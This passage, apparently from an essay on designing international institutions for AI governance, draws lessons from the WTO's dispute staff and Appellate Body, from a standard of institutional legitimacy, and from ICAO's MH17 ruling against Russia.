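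The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it. An AI treaty that relied on judges could avoid this by electing them by majority vote, or by letting each one serve until a successor takes over. The same measures could protect a secretariat whose director-general needs every member's approval.

### The staff behind the panels

WTO rulings carry the names of panellists, but permanent staff do much of the work on them. Governments created this arrangement because diplomats had made bad rulings. In 1981 a panel's decision on Spain's treatment of imported soybean oil contained such obvious legal mistakes that members unanimously rejected it, and even Spain, which had won, was concerned. Members then set up a legal office to advise the diplomats. It had three staff in the 1980s, and by 2018 the WTO had about 90 permanent staff working on disputes.

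This history is good evidence that diplomats can misjudge a technical case. Governments responded by keeping the diplomats as judges and giving them expert staff to help. However, the staff became much more influential than governments had expected, according to the lawyer Joost Pauwelyn and the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc. *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?*, their paper, describes staff proposing panellists, drafting questions for hearings, joining private deliberations and writing the rulings. Before the panellists first meet, the staff also give them an "issues paper", which sets out the facts, the legal questions and the relevant past rulings. The governments in the dispute never see it.

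Pauwelyn and Pelc's separate study, *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, used two kinds of text analysis to examine who writes the rulings. The first compared the legal reasoning in 5,146 pairs of panel reports, measuring similarity by dividing what two texts had in common by everything that appeared in either. Sharing a staff member increased similarity about three times as much as sharing a panellist did. Once the researchers accounted for the subject of the dispute, sharing a panellist made no clear difference.

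In the second, they built profiles of individual writers from their academic articles, based on short strings of letters and words that people use without thinking. They then ran four versions of a test to see whose habits best matched each of 23 rulings. Of the 69 results clear enough to identify an author, 62 pointed to staff and seven to panellists. When they tried the method on people who had not worked on a case, it wrongly identified them as the author 1.4% of the time.

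The 62 results are weaker evidence than 62 separate tests would be, because they come from repeated tests on the same 23 rulings. The data end with a 2004 case, after which the WTO stopped publishing the names of the staff who worked on each dispute. Still, two different methods gave the same answer. Staff also seemed to write more of the rulings in cases with many legal claims or wide importance, the kind where an AI council would rely on experts most.

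Someone can write a ruling without deciding it. *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?* objects that the tests detect style and can't show whose ideas a ruling contains. Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that panellists have the final say but argue that whoever drafts the reasoning also shapes the decision. The best test would be to compare the secret issues papers with the final rulings and see how often panellists disagreed with the advice.

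The other critics, Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), know the system from inside. In *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, they reply that staff must follow a panel's instructions and that panellists contribute to staff performance reviews. When the secretariat was short of staff and suggested that several panels go ahead without staff help, members chose to wait. Marceau worked on disputes as a WTO official, so she was partly defending her own job, but the members' choice is strong evidence that they valued the help.

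Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former head of the WTO's legal division, responded to Pauwelyn and Pelc in *Some Remarks on “Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?”* (2019). He points out that anonymous officials assist the highest courts in many European countries. He thinks the real weakness is part-time judges on low pay, and would appoint better ones full time. That would help in AI cases too, since a council member who has two days to read a file will probably sign what the staff have written.

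Staff influence also became an issue in the Appellate Body's last days. In December 2019 its American chair, Thomas Graham, called for the director of its staff to resign, saying the director had steered members towards his own views. The American government's main complaints were about the rulings. But the dispute shows that a secretariat that formally only assists, roughly level 2 on the scale of staff authority, can be accused of controlling the verdict.

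### When unelected staff may have influence

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard that helps to judge such arrangements. They distinguish having the right to rule from being widely thought to have it. They argue that the consent of states isn't enough to give an institution that right, because many governments don't represent their people and a small country can hardly refuse to join the WTO. Even in a democracy, voters have very little control over officials several steps removed from anyone they elected.

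Under their standard, an institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It must not persist in serious injustice, must do more good than the realistic alternatives, and must act in line with its stated aims and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to challenge what it does and press for changes.

The WTO's staff do well on results, since governments hired them to prevent bad rulings and would rather wait for their help than do without it. They do worse on openness, because the treaty says that they assist panels, and few outsiders would guess from this that they write most of the text. A drafter who accepts this standard could let an AI agency's staff write draft findings for its council if the agency published the draft, named its authors and made the council explain any changes. Pauwelyn and Pelc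 suggest similar openness at the WTO and limits on how long staff may serve.

American opposition alone would not make the Appellate Body illegitimate under this standard, because Buchanan and Keohane don't require every democracy to consent. They also think people should try to reform a flawed but legitimate institution before rejecting it, though the United States could reply that it had already complained for 20 years.

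The standard is less helpful with China, because it gives special weight to the consent of democracies. An AI agency could meet every condition of the standard and still fail because China didn't accept its right to rule.

### A council of governments finds against Russia

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. A Dutch-led criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. Russia denied any involvement, and in July 2015 it vetoed a Security Council proposal for an international tribunal.

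Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia at ICAO in March 2022 over the downing of flight MH17. ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight and lets a council of 36 governments settle disputes between members. The council first confirmed that it had authority to hear the case. Russia walked out of the proceedings in June 2024, calling them a "farce", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (2024).

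On 12 May 2025, about three years and two months after the case began, the council voted that Russia had broken its obligations. ICAO (2025) called this the first time the council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between members. No official vote count seems to be public, though the UK Government's *MH17* describes "a clear majority". The American Society of International Law (ASIL) dates the finding to 30 June, probably because the council adopted its written decision then.

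So governments will sometimes rule against a great power, and ICAO's rules made this easier than it would be in the Security Council. No member of ICAO's council has a veto, and a government can't vote on its own dispute, which kept Australia from voting. Russia had lost its seat in 2022. The decision was also fairly easy politically, because many council members had already imposed sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

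The council has been gentler with the United States. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian one, killing 290. ICAO's staff investigated both cases. The council condemned the use of force against the Korean aircraft, but in the Iranian case it only deplored a tragic accident. The American crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter, while the Soviet pilot had followed his target closely before firing, so some difference was fair. But the council never said the United States had broken the rules. Even with the staff's findings in both cases, governments were less willing to judge the United States than the Soviet Union.

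ICAO's staff had a smaller part in the MH17 case, which gave Russia a way to attack the decision. According to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*, Russia said the decision relied on an investigation by one interested party, the Netherlands, and on false facts mostly from another, Ukraine. Russia would probably have rejected an inquiry by ICAO's staff too, but other governments might have found one easier to defend.

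Australia and the Netherlands wanted ICAO to make Russia negotiate in good faith and within set deadlines, according to UNITED24 Media's *ICAO Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing Citing Violation of Aviation Law*. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It challenged the decision "on all grounds", including the facts and the council's authority, AP (2025) reports. Nine days later, Russia fell six votes short of regaining a seat on the council, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025).

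The appeal suspends the decision, so Russia has gained time, as the United States did with its steel appeals. *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025) explains that this is also the first appeal to ask the court to review an ICAO ruling on the merits. But Russia can't block the appointment of judges to stop the court from hearing the case. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect them by majority, without a veto, and Russia's own candidate lost in November 2023.
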